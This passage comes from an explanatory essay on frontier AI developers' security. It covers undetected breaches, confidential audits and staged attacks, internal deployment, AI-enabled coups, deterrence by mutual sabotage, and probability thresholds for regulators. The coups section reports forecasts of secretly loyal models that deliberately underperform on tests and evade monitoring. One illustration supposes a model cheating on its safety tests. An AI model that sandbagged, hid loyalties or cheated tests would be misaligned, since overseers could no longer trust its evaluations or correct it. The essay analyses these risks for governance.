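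A very bad result, such as DeepSeek's open database, is more informative, because most companies manage to avoid that kind of exposure.

### What stays hidden

None of these sources covers undiscovered intrusions, so a developer can honestly report a year without break-ins and be wrong. Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that companies hire to investigate break-ins, reported a median of 11 days between break-in and discovery for the cases it handled in 2024. That figure includes extortion gangs, who reveal themselves to demand payment. Skilled spies stay much longer. In September 2025, Google's researchers described suspected Chinese intruders who used malware called BRICKSTORM and went unnoticed for an average of 393 days. Other intruders were inside the Starwood hotel group's reservation system from 2014 until 2018. All of these figures exclude intruders who were never discovered.

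Governments sometimes discover a breach before the company does. In 2023 the US State Department noticed that hackers linked to China were reading its Microsoft-hosted email, and told Microsoft. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and outside experts, investigated with access to people at the company. It concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft held the usual security certificates at the time. The board's report is about the best public account of a large technology company's security, and it exists only because someone outside Microsoft detected the intrusion. In January 2025 the government dismissed the members of the board, which had been the body most likely to write a similar report about an AI developer.

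Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a committee of Congress that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which he runs, have a private agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities. Many developers also have voluntary channels to the US government. He asked for clearer guidance on when information that companies volunteer might become public. This is reasonable, because a company may stop disclosing its flaws if journalists can obtain the information. But Meserole's forum depends on the companies for support, and the arrangement leaves the public knowing much less than the companies and officials do.

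Official labels can also mislead outsiders about a developer's security. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in 2026. According to Nolan, the designation came out of a dispute over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and found the government's actions retaliatory, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. The label is poor evidence about who can copy Claude's weights, whatever the courts finally decide.

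### How much could a developer safely publish?

Publishing everything about a developer's security would help thieves, because a list of unrepaired flaws would show them how to get in. Delaney and colleagues think that even a description of a company's safeguards against insiders could help an insider get around them. But a defence that fails as soon as somebody describes it was probably weak already. Cryptographers have long assumed that the enemy knows how a system works, and they keep only the keys secret.

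Developers can publish some facts about their security with little risk, but should keep others secret. A developer could say that copying weights requires two people's approval, since a thief would still have to win over both. It could say how many people have access, which would give a spy a rough idea of the number of targets but not their names. It could also describe a successful test attack after fixing the flaws that the attack exploited. It should not reveal the names of the people with access, the rules that set off an alarm, or any unfixed flaw. Many developers now publish less than this, and keeping the number of people with access secret protects a company's reputation at least as much as its weights.

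### Proposals for confidential inspection

An inspector who is allowed to see everything but publish very little could avoid much of this conflict. The proposals differ on who the inspector should be and how much to rely on the company's own account.

As a first step, Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers give regulators a confidential annex about insider threats. It would cover the number of people at each level of access, how the company vets them, its record of security violations and its defences against people who try to trick staff. This would cost little and give regulators facts that are missing from public documents. But the company would still be describing itself, and a regulator with few security experts might not know which answers to doubt.

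Others want private auditors to check the answers. Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose giving outside auditors deep access to non-public information, with four levels of assurance. The lowest is a time-limited audit, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Such audits would make it much riskier for a developer to give a false answer. However, auditors who are both competent and independent are hard to find, since few firms have the skills and those that do may depend on the same developers for other work, as Irregular does.

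Governments could also test the companies' security by staging attacks on them, with permission. The American nuclear regulator stages a mock attack on each nuclear power plant at least once every three years. It publishes a summary of the results and withholds details that would help real attackers. The Bank of England has a similar scheme for computer systems, called CBEST, in which testers imitate the groups most likely to attack a particular bank. The tested bank and its regulators see the findings, and the public gets general lessons without names.

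Such a test comes closest to measuring RAND's levels, because the inspectors find out whether an attack of a given kind succeeds. A government could also base the test on secret knowledge of what foreign spies do. But a team with a few months can't imitate an intelligence agency willing to spend years recruiting an engineer, so a company that passed might still be vulnerable to such an agency. The inspectors' files would be worth stealing, since they would describe the weaknesses of every leading developer. And a company might hesitate to show its defences to a government that it is fighting in court, as Anthropic is.

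Evaluators could also work inside the companies. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company accepts embedded evaluators without waiting for other developers, but insists that the other steps for slowing down AI development cover the whole industry. Someone there every day could notice a pattern of ignored alarms, like the one at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, that a test every three years would almost certainly miss. But the evaluators might grow friendly with the people they watch. Rotating them would help, though each new evaluator would need months to learn how the company works.

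Under any of these schemes, the public could get a short statement giving the test date, the class of attacker the inspectors imitated and whether they reached the weights. The inspectors would have to withhold a bad result until the company had fixed the weaknesses, because publishing it sooner would show thieves which company to target. Even with that delay, an investor would learn more from the statement than from most published frameworks. Well-defended developers would then have a reason to volunteer for testing, and outsiders could ask other developers why they had not.

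## Can a tightly secured project be the more dangerous one?

A developer could stop every simulated attempt to steal its model's weights and still be building a model that it can't control or that its leaders intend to misuse. Good defences reduce the risk of theft, which is only one part of the overall danger. Some researchers argue that they can also increase other risks, because the measures that keep spies out may also keep out most of the people who could object to what is happening inside the project.

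Most arguments that security hides danger are about secrecy, which often accompanies security but is different from it. Security limits who can copy or change a model, while secrecy limits who knows what the model can do and how it behaves. A developer can have excellent security and still tell a regulator everything. It is also possible for a developer with poor security to keep everything secret until somebody breaks in.

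### Fewer people who could object

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examines "internal deployment", in which a developer makes an AI system available only to itself. It might open the system to all its staff, to selected teams or only to its leaders. Choosing teams by expertise or security clearance reduces some risks, but fewer people then know what the system is used for. If only the leaders have access, and strict confidentiality agreements protect the secret, Stix and colleagues expect little or no meaningful oversight.

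Calder, the invented developer, would cut its yearly risk of an insider failure from about 26 per cent to 2 per cent by letting only 20 of its 300 researchers reach the weights. But suppose that the model starts cheating on its safety tests, that everyone with access notices, and that each of them has a 2 per cent chance of telling the board or a regulator. With *n* such people,

chance of at least one warning = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

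which is 99.8 per cent for 300 people and only 33 per cent for 20. (The 2 per cent is invented, and real colleagues influence one another.) Calder can avoid most of this loss by letting all 300 researchers read the test results while only 20 can touch the weights. A company that restricts both has made itself harder to rob and harder to correct.

Outsiders lose a source of warning too. Anyone can try a model that is on sale, so a public release shows governments and rival researchers roughly how far AI has come. Stix and colleagues worry most about a company that uses an unreleased model to speed up its own AI research. They start from an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given performance to a third each year, and suppose that the model raises this yearly improvement from threefold to ninefold. A year's progress at the old pace would then take *t* years, where

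9ᵗ = 3, so *t* = ½

The company would be moving twice as fast, and because the gains come from software, it might not need to buy extra chips or power, which outsiders could notice. The numbers are only an illustration, and the argument that outsiders might see no sign of the speedup doesn't depend on them.

Developers already keep models to themselves for a while before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 for about six months. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because that would help competitors. Stix and colleagues think Safe Superintelligence, a company that says it has one goal and one product, will very likely release nothing until it has built superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

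In April 2025 they wrote that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. The laws in California and New York now require large developers to report on the risks of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. Still, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) found that governments and the public generally lacked basic knowledge of what companies were running internally. And at the faster pace in the example, a quarterly report would cover as much progress as used to take six months.

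### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

The Soviet biological weapons programme was extremely secretive but also fatally careless. The Soviet Union had joined the 1972 treaty banning such weapons but kept developing them. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. Two local pathologists hid notes and tissue samples that later helped show that the victims had inhaled the spores.

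Boris Yeltsin, who was the regional Communist Party chief at the time, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues then traced where the victims had been, and reported in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Science, 1994) that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and that livestock had died farther along the same line.

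Ken Alibek, a senior official in another part of the programme who moved to the United States, described the cause in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999). A worker had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust pipe and left a note about it. The supervisor didn't copy the note into the logbook, and the next shift switched on the machinery with no filter in place. Alibek heard the story from others, so the details may be wrong.

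Secrecy probably increased the harm from the Sverdlovsk leak more than it increased the chance of a leak. Somebody could forget a filter in any laboratory. In 1978 a medical photographer died of smallpox after working above a university laboratory in Birmingham, England, that studied the virus openly. The British government commissioned an inquiry and published its report, whereas Soviet doctors had to treat an epidemic while their own government hid its source.

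The comparison with AI is limited because the Soviet programme was illegal and hid from inspectors for that reason. Its secrecy was as much a result of wrongdoing as a cause of danger. A company does nothing similar by hiding its weights from thieves, but it deserves more suspicion if it refuses to let any inspector see its test results and gives security as the reason.

### A powerful model for a few people

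Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers models that surpass the best human experts at skills such as hacking, weapons design and political strategy. People who seize a government have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some refuse. If AI systems did their work, a plotter would need far fewer people's help.

As models become more dangerous, a developer has good security reasons to cut off access to them, first for the public and then for most of its own staff. Those restrictions may not bind a chief executive, who could demand unmonitored access citing productivity or legal risk, or a head of state, who could cite national security. Once AI systems do most of the research, few human researchers may be left to notice anything odd. The executive could then order the systems to give the next generation of models a secret loyalty to him, which those models would pass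 on to their successors, perhaps including some that control military equipment. A secretly loyal model could also deliberately do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimate it.

Strong defences against foreign spies wouldn't stop any of these steps. RAND's security levels rate how well a model is protected against copying, and a chief executive doesn't need to copy a model his company already runs.

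Forethought recommends more security, designed to guard against the company's leaders as well as outsiders. It proposes that separate teams control different stages of development and that several people review all the code. It also proposes that the developer compute a digital fingerprint of the finished weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and store it in several safe places. A determined leader might abolish these safeguards, but Forethought hopes that many would-be plotters are opportunists who would never start without an easy chance.

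The report also recommends sharing the most dangerous abilities with a limited group, including auditors, government safety institutes and more than one branch of government. This is meant to reduce the risk of a coup by one person with sole access, without making the abilities available to terrorists. The risk of a coup also makes Forethought wary of merging the leading developers into one government project. A merger could improve security and end the race between companies, but there might be nobody outside the project with the skill to check its models, and the armed forces would depend on one supplier. Forethought would avoid a merger unless other risks made it necessary.

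A later forum post, *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, raises the opposite danger. It argues that hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos will soon spread to other developers and eventually to open models, and that a smaller group could then disrupt a country at a critical moment. If so, leaks help plotters too, and loose security doesn't protect against them. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter adds that a human plotter would make things easy for a model with its own aims, because the plotter would have to trust the model to seize power and couldn't easily use other people to monitor it.

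All of this is a forecast, since nobody has tried such a coup. It is most convincing if one project is far ahead, because otherwise other developers' models could help detect or resist the plot. The best open models now trail the best closed ones by only a few months, which makes a lasting monopoly seem less likely. But Forethought argues that a lead of a few months could become enormous once AI speeds up its own development. A secured project with that kind of lead would be much more worrying than one with several close competitors.

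### The case for locking down first

People who put security first reply that an unsecured project can't keep any safety promise about its weights. A developer may promise to refuse to serve terrorists or to keep its model away from dictators, but that promise doesn't bind someone who steals the model. *Securing AI from exfiltration* aims to prevent outcomes such as a state stealing a leading model and using it for surveillance and war to establish a lasting totalitarian government. Theft could therefore lead to the same concentration of power that critics of secrecy fear.

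Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for this view in *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, soon after OpenAI dismissed him. He wrote that the leading companies treated security as an afterthought and that Google DeepMind admitted to being at level 0, the lowest on its own scale. He wanted data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases. He also wanted researchers to work in rooms built for secret material, under constant monitoring and with less freedom to leave. He thought this would require government help, partly because companies can't threaten people with prison for leaking secrets.

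His argument was about safety as well as rivalry with China, since he thought a secure lead of one or two years would leave room for an extra six months of safety work. He accepted that security might slow research by 10 per cent and called this a problem of the commons. A company that tightened security alone might fall behind its competitors, but the country would gain if every company did so.

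Outside estimates now put the leading companies at roughly SL3, so they seem to have acted on part of his advice. He expected American companies to be years ahead if they could protect their methods. Today's gap is a few months, which might mean that the methods leaked, as he feared, or that Chinese developers were better than he thought. In either case, a lockdown now could protect only the current lead.

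The proposal would also make it harder for staff to raise an alarm. Aschenbrenner says he shared a safety document with outside researchers while at OpenAI. Under the rules he recommended, doing so might have led to prosecution.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because a developer can protect its secrets from thieves and still be open with inspectors. Stix and colleagues, who worry about secrecy, want developers to tell cleared staff and relevant government agencies about a model's abilities, test results and safeguards before using it internally. They do not ask companies to publish everything. In return, a government might offer help with energy supplies and security. Aschenbrenner could accept that without giving up any security measures. Every extra person who knows a secret might leak it, but an inspector can usually judge a safety test without being able to copy the weights.

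### What secrecy did for the Manhattan Project

The American atomic bomb project in the Second World War had some of the strictest security of its time. The Army censored letters, gave places and people code names, and told most workers only what their own job required. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team, still passed the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at the same laboratory, separately gave them secrets. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American design.

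Fuchs had passed British vetting, and the Americans relied on it. He had legitimate access, so fences and censors were of limited use against him. People could likewise see an AI developer's elaborate security and wrongly infer that its secrets are safe.

The Manhattan Project's secrecy worked better against its overseers than against Soviet spies. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led an investigation of wartime spending, asked about a mysterious plant in Washington state. The secretary of war asked him to drop the matter, and he did. Truman received a full briefing only after he became president in April 1945. By then Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, had been in contact with Soviet intelligence for more than three years.

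The uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, is a clearer case than Sverdlovsk of secrecy itself making an accident more likely. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that staff there were storing dissolved uranium in quantities that might have started a chain reaction. The Army hadn't told them enough physics to know that uranium in water becomes dangerous in much smaller amounts. Feynman insisted that they couldn't run the plant safely without knowing this, so the Army let him explain it, and that one frank conversation was enough to fix the problem.

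None of this proves the project should have been open. Aschenbrenner recounts that Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed in 1940 not to publish his measurements of graphite. German scientists had made a faulty measurement, couldn't check it against his, and chose heavy water over graphite for their reactors. Aschenbrenner believes this doomed the German bomb. Historians disagree about how much it mattered, since the German project had other troubles. But secrecy plausibly kept a dangerous technology from a dangerous government, at least for a time. The spies saved the Soviet Union a year or two on its own bomb, by common estimate.

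### How a rival sees the locks

A foreign government may see a well-defended AI project differently. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a possible future in which countries prevent dangerous AI by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, presents a well-known version of this idea called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to deter nuclear war.

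Wildeford and Delaney set out the reasoning behind mutual sabotage in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. The first country to build superintelligence might become too powerful for even nuclear-armed rivals to resist. A rival that believed this would rather risk war than wait. It could start by secretly spoiling training runs, move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centres. The leading country would foresee this and prefer to slow down and negotiate. Each side would hold back because it knew the other could wreck its work.

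If the theory behind MAIM is right, weak security helps to keep the peace. A commenter defending MAIM below Wildeford and Delaney's article argues that states should preserve the mutual vulnerability of their projects and might agree not to harden them. The commenter also counts stealing weights as a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two sides. By that reasoning, strong security deprives a rival of one way to stop the project.

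A rival might well see hardening as preparation to dominate, and the rival might be right. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative American strategy of threatening massive retaliation, hardening AI projects and hiding their progress. They call it risky but note that it "retains the option of decisive US victory". A Chinese official who read that sentence would have reason to worry about a new underground data centre. Yet a developer might want the same building to keep a dangerous model away from criminals or to contain a model that misbehaves, and the rival can't tell these motives apart by looking at the building.

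Tighter security could also make a crisis more violent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile attack, and that this situation would be dangerously unstable.

Many critics doubt that deterrence by sabotage would work, partly because AI progress is hard to observe. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal acknowledges. Under the proposal, the threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade a rival to allow inspections. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, argues that this is circular, because a state needs to see a violation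 before it can credibly threaten to punish it.

Sabotage may also only delay a project. A developer can restore a damaged model from an earlier copy or move its work to other machines. MIRI estimates that even Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games MIRI's analyst had seen, the two sides slowed each other down but neither stopped, though the analyst admits the sample is small.

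The size of the prize makes the problem worse. Suppose that a state expects to gain *G* if its project succeeds and to lose *C* if sabotage stops it, and that sabotage works with probability *s*. If it cares only about the average result, it will go ahead when

(1 − *s*) × *G* > *s* × *C*

If the state thinks the gain is worth 100 times the loss, sabotage has to work about 99 per cent of the time to deter it. A lower success rate might deter a cautious government. If sabotage is too unreliable to deter the state, the rival has to threaten something much worse than a broken data centre, and that could lead to a wider war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

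In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into permanent dominance. Hendrycks has suggested drawing a clear line at any project that sets thousands of AI systems to do fully automated AI research. He expects such a project to take months and to be visible enough for a rival to disrupt. MIRI thinks it might go too fast for that, and would rather draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering huge amounts of computing power, because both are easier to watch from abroad.

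If the critics are right, leaving a project open to sabotage does little to keep the peace and makes theft easier. Even if Hendrycks and his colleagues are right, staying open to sabotage conflicts less with ordinary security than it first appears. The strongest states could still get past SL3 defences, so a project could adopt those without upsetting the balance. The conflict begins at SL4 and SL5, which aim to keep such states out. A government that wanted those defences could offer to let its rival inspect its projects in exchange. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes sabotage threats as stable only if each side can both see the other's projects and disrupt them, and inspections would provide only the ability to see them.

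## How much should weak security count when deciding what to do?

An outsider who finds weak security at an AI project has to decide how much more to suspect the project, and then what to do. Courts and doctors also have to act on incomplete evidence, and scholars of law and medicine have worked out methods for both steps. But these methods need numbers, and for AI developers those numbers are mostly guesses.

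### From a finding to a probability

Suppose, using invented figures, that an outsider thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a project is reckless, and then learns that its defences fall below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders. Suppose also that 80 per cent of reckless projects and 40 per cent of careful ones fall below SL3. Out of 100 projects, 20 would be reckless, and 16 of those would fall below SL3. Of the 80 careful projects, 32 would fall below it. So 16 of the 48 projects below SL3 would be reckless, which raises the outsider's estimate from 20 to 33 per cent.

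The 80 per cent is the chance that a reckless project is below SL3, not the chance that a project below SL3 is reckless. The two are easy to confuse, a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the example of blood at a crime scene that matches the defendant's, when 5 per cent of unconnected people would also match. If the chance that the blood was his was 1 per cent before the test, the match raises it to only about 17 per cent, not 95 per cent.

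The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a finding separately from the starting estimate. It is the probability of the finding if the project is reckless, divided by its probability if the project is careful. To use it, one multiplies:

new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds

A 20 per cent chance means odds of 20 to 80, or ¼. The likelihood ratio for falling below SL3 is 80/40 = 2, so the new odds are ½, or one reckless project for every two careful ones. This is again a 33 per cent chance. The table applies the same method to two other invented findings, each starting from 20 per cent.

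| Finding | Reckless projects with it | Careful projects with it | Likelihood ratio | Chance of recklessness if found | Chance if ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls below SL3 | 80% | 40% | 2 | 33% | 8% |
| Falls below SL4 | 98% | 95% | 1.03 | 20.5% | 9% |
| Ignored a serious security warning | 50% | 10% | 5 | 56% | 12% |

Given the threat from foreign spies, falling below SL4 is more serious than the table makes it seem, but it hardly distinguishes one developer from another. *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3, so an outsider learns almost nothing about the character of one of them from finding out that it is below SL4. Finding out that a developer had reached SL4 would be more useful, because so few have.

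Rare findings can be useless as evidence too. The encyclopedia describes a child who rocks back and forth, which only 3 per cent of children who haven't suffered abuse do. The figure may also be 3 per cent for abused children, in which case the rocking is not evidence of abuse. A break-in by an elite spy agency may be similar, since it is unusual but could happen to a careful developer about as easily as to a reckless one.

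Outsiders also rarely know a developer's security level for certain. If they judge correctly whether a project is below SL3 only 80 per cent of the time, an estimate of "below SL3" has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 and raises the chance of recklessness to 28 per cent, instead of the 33 per cent it would reach if they were certain.

### Signs that share a cause

If a project is below SL3 and has also ignored a serious warning, multiplying the two likelihood ratios gives 2 × 5 = 10, and a 71 per cent chance of recklessness. The multiplication is correct only if, among reckless projects, those that ignored a warning are no more likely than the rest to fall below SL3, and the same is true among careful projects.

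A British court heard a similar calculation in the case of Sally Clark, whose two baby sons had died in 1996 and 1998. A paediatrician put the chance of one unexplained cot death in such a family at 1 in 8,543, then squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two. Squaring is valid only if the deaths are independent, but a family's genes or surroundings might make both more likely. The jury convicted her of murder, and an appeal court later overturned the verdict.

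The calculation still works if recklessness causes several of the bad signs, since that is the link the outsider is trying to detect, but it can go wrong if the signs share another cause. For example, a security team too small for a fast-growing company might miss a warning and also leave the company below SL3, however much its managers care about safety. One sign may also cause the other, if the warning was about the weakness that keeps the project below SL3.

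In the extreme case, every project that ignores a serious warning falls below SL3 as a result. An outsider who already knows about the warning then learns nothing more from the low security level, so the chance stays at 56 per cent. The true figure is probably between 56 and 71 per cent, but nobody has the data to say where.

Counting repeated evidence as new is a cruder version of the same error. The encyclopedia gives the example of two security cameras pointed at the same spot, where a second picture of somebody who looks like the defendant adds little to the first. Three newspaper articles about one leaked memo likewise add little to one article. Public ratings have this problem too, because publishing a lot can raise a company's scores on both security and safety.

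### When somebody has seen the tests

An outsider who knows how a developer tests its models, and what it does when a test goes badly, has much less need to use its security as a sign of general care, because they already have more direct evidence.

Suppose that 90 per cent of careful projects, but only 15 per cent of reckless ones, finish their dangerous-capability tests before every release and delay the release if the results are bad. When an inspector confirms that a project does this, the chance that it is reckless falls from 20 per cent to 4 per cent. The inspector then learns that the project is below SL3. Reckless projects that test this well are presumably unusual, and their security may be unusual too. If half of them are below SL3, compared with 40 per cent of careful ones, the chance that this project is reckless rises only to 5 per cent.

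It could rise further if the inspector saw only part of what the company does. Good tests before public release are little evidence of how a company handles a model it uses only internally, so weak security could still be a useful hint there. Weak security also remains direct evidence of the danger of theft, whatever the inspector thinks of the tests.

### What a mistake costs

The right decision depends on more than probability. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria with a suspicious lesion in the lung. A doctor may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because delay can kill, but wants to be almost certain that the lesion is cancer before starting chemotherapy.

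Let *p* be the chance that a developer is reckless. Let *A* be the cost of acting against a careful developer, and *B* the cost of holding back from a reckless one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *A*, because it is a mistake only if the developer is careful. Holding back has an expected cost of *p* × *B*. Acting is therefore better when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *A*

which rearranges to

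*p* > *A* / (*A* + *B*)

If wrongly acting and wrongly failing to act are equally bad, one should act when the probability of wider danger is above 50 per cent. If wrongly acting is nine times worse, the threshold is 90 per cent.

The harm from a mistake has to be measured against the outcome of the right decision in the same situation. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) do this for medicine in *The threshold model revisited*. They define the benefit of a treatment as how much better off a sick patient is with it than without it, and the harm as how much worse off a healthy person is with it. Leaving out the value of correct decisions can change the result a good deal. Jellema (2025) shows this in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, using the old idea that convicting an innocent person is ten times worse than acquitting a guilty one. If only the mistakes count,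 conviction requires a 91 per cent probability of guilt. If convicting a guilty person also does as much good as acquitting one does harm, the threshold falls to 83 per cent.

People disagree widely about how bad each kind of mistake is. Jellema cites a survey about physically restraining patients in psychiatric hospitals. The median former patient considered one unnecessary restraint as bad as 141 failures to restrain somebody who needed it, while the median psychiatrist considered one such failure as bad as seven unnecessary restraints. By the simple rule, the patient would want to be more than 99 per cent sure that a restraint was needed before using it, and the psychiatrist only about 13 per cent sure. An AI company and its regulator could easily disagree as much.

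### Questions, inspections, sanctions and sabotage

The costs in this table are invented, but the order of the responses should be fairly uncontroversial.

| Response | Cost of acting against a careful developer | Cost of holding back from a reckless one | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | $0.1 million | $9.9 million | 1% |
| Inspection | $27.5 million | $82.5 million | 25% |
| Sanctions, if nobody can inspect first | $200 million | $100 million | 67% |
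| Sabotage by a rival state | $99 billion | $1 billion | 99% |

At the starting estimate of 20 per cent, a regulator should ask questions but not yet inspect. Learning that the project is below SL3 raises the estimate to 33 per cent, which is enough to justify an inspection but far from enough to justify sanctions or force. Learning only that it is below SL4 raises the estimate to just 20.5 per cent, so the regulator should keep asking questions.

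With these costs, the SL3 finding changes whether someone should inspect only if their starting estimate was between about 14 and 25 per cent. People with higher estimates would have inspected anyway, and those with lower estimates still wouldn't.

Suppose an inspection costs $7.5 million in staff time and delay, and leads to sanctions for 90 per cent of reckless developers and 10 per cent of careful ones. Inspecting a careful developer then has an expected cost of $27.5 million, which is the $7.5 million plus a 10 per cent chance of a wrongful sanction costing $200 million. Inspecting a reckless one has an expected net benefit of $82.5 million, which is a 90 per cent chance of avoiding $100 million in harm, less the $7.5 million.

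For the project at 33 per cent, a bad report would raise the chance of recklessness to 82 per cent and justify sanctions, while a good one would lower it to about 5. The inspection would be worth paying for because it could change the regulator's decision. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* points out that medical tests, too, are useful only if the result is likely to affect treatment. An inspector who merely checked certificates might object to 60 per cent of reckless developers and 40 per cent of careful ones. A bad report would then raise the chance to only 43 per cent, and a good one would lower it to 25. Neither figure justifies sanctions, so the visit would waste money.

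Being able to inspect also makes it harder to justify punishing a developer straight away. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes two thresholds that doctors use. They neither test nor treat below the lower one, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. With the costs in the table, the regulator should inspect when the probability is between 25 and about 91 per cent, and impose sanctions without an inspection only above that. Even the ignored warning, at 56 per cent, justifies an inspection but not immediate sanctions.

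European regulators can already escalate in this way. The European Commission says its AI Office prefers to start with technical dialogue with developers. According to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), since 2 August the office has also been able to demand documents, examine models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

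For sanctions, a high probability may not be enough if it comes only from statistics about similar companies. Legal scholars discuss an imaginary prison yard where 99 of 100 prisoners kill a guard and nobody knows which one took no part. Any prisoner picked at random is 99 per cent likely to be guilty, yet most people feel that a court shouldn't convict him on that alone. Some scholars think this feeling is just a prejudice against statistics. Still, a company would have a fair complaint if a regulator fined it because "most developers below SL3 are reckless". Ignoring a warning is better grounds for a sanction because it is something the company itself did.

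For sabotage, *B* should include only the harm that sabotage would prevent beyond what inspections and sanctions could. Anyone who expects a reckless project to cause a catastrophe could object that the table makes force look too hard to justify, since raising *B* from $1 billion to $1 trillion would lower the threshold from 99 to 9 per cent and make a project at 33 per cent a legitimate target. But critics of deterrence by sabotage doubt that it would do more than delay a project.

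Sabotage could also start a war. Suppose that sabotaging a project known to be reckless would prevent $10 billion of expected harm but carry a 1 per cent chance of a war costing $10 trillion. The expected cost of the war is $100 billion, so sabotage would be a mistake whatever the evidence about the project's security.

### Demanding better security from a careful developer

A regulator doesn't need to suspect a developer of anything to demand better protection for its model weights. If an upgrade costs *U* a year and reduces the expected harm from theft by *R*, it is worth demanding whenever

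*R* > *U*

and the chance of recklessness doesn't appear. In the earlier illustration of theft, better guarding reduced the expected harm from a leading model from $30 million to $6 million a year. An upgrade would therefore be worth up to $24 million a year, including the cost of slower research, even if the developer's managers were the most conscientious people in the industry.

Governments already treat some other dangerous industries this way. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) describes American security rules that apply to whole classes of operators, including nuclear plants and high-risk chemical facilities. A chemical plant has to guard against theft and sabotage because of what it stores, even if nobody has shown that its owner is careless.

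Common rules would also reduce the competitive disadvantage that Aschenbrenner described for a company that tightens its security alone, at least among companies under the same government. Suspicion of individual companies can't do that, since even a careful developer facing that disadvantage might fall below SL3.

Mitch and colleagues warn that strict standards could keep small companies out of the market, slow research and give an advantage to foreign developers who don't have to follow them. They recommend matching requirements to each developer's risk and capacity, with corrective plans and graduated penalties for those that fall short. A developer that misses a deadline because its new data centre is late could then get a revised plan, while one that repeatedly ignores inspectors would face a fine or suspension.

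A regulator who uses both arguments has to keep them separate. Theft would do harm whether or not the developer is reckless, so that harm belongs in the case for a security upgrade. Counting it again as a harm of leaving a reckless developer alone would make sanctions look easier to justify than they are.
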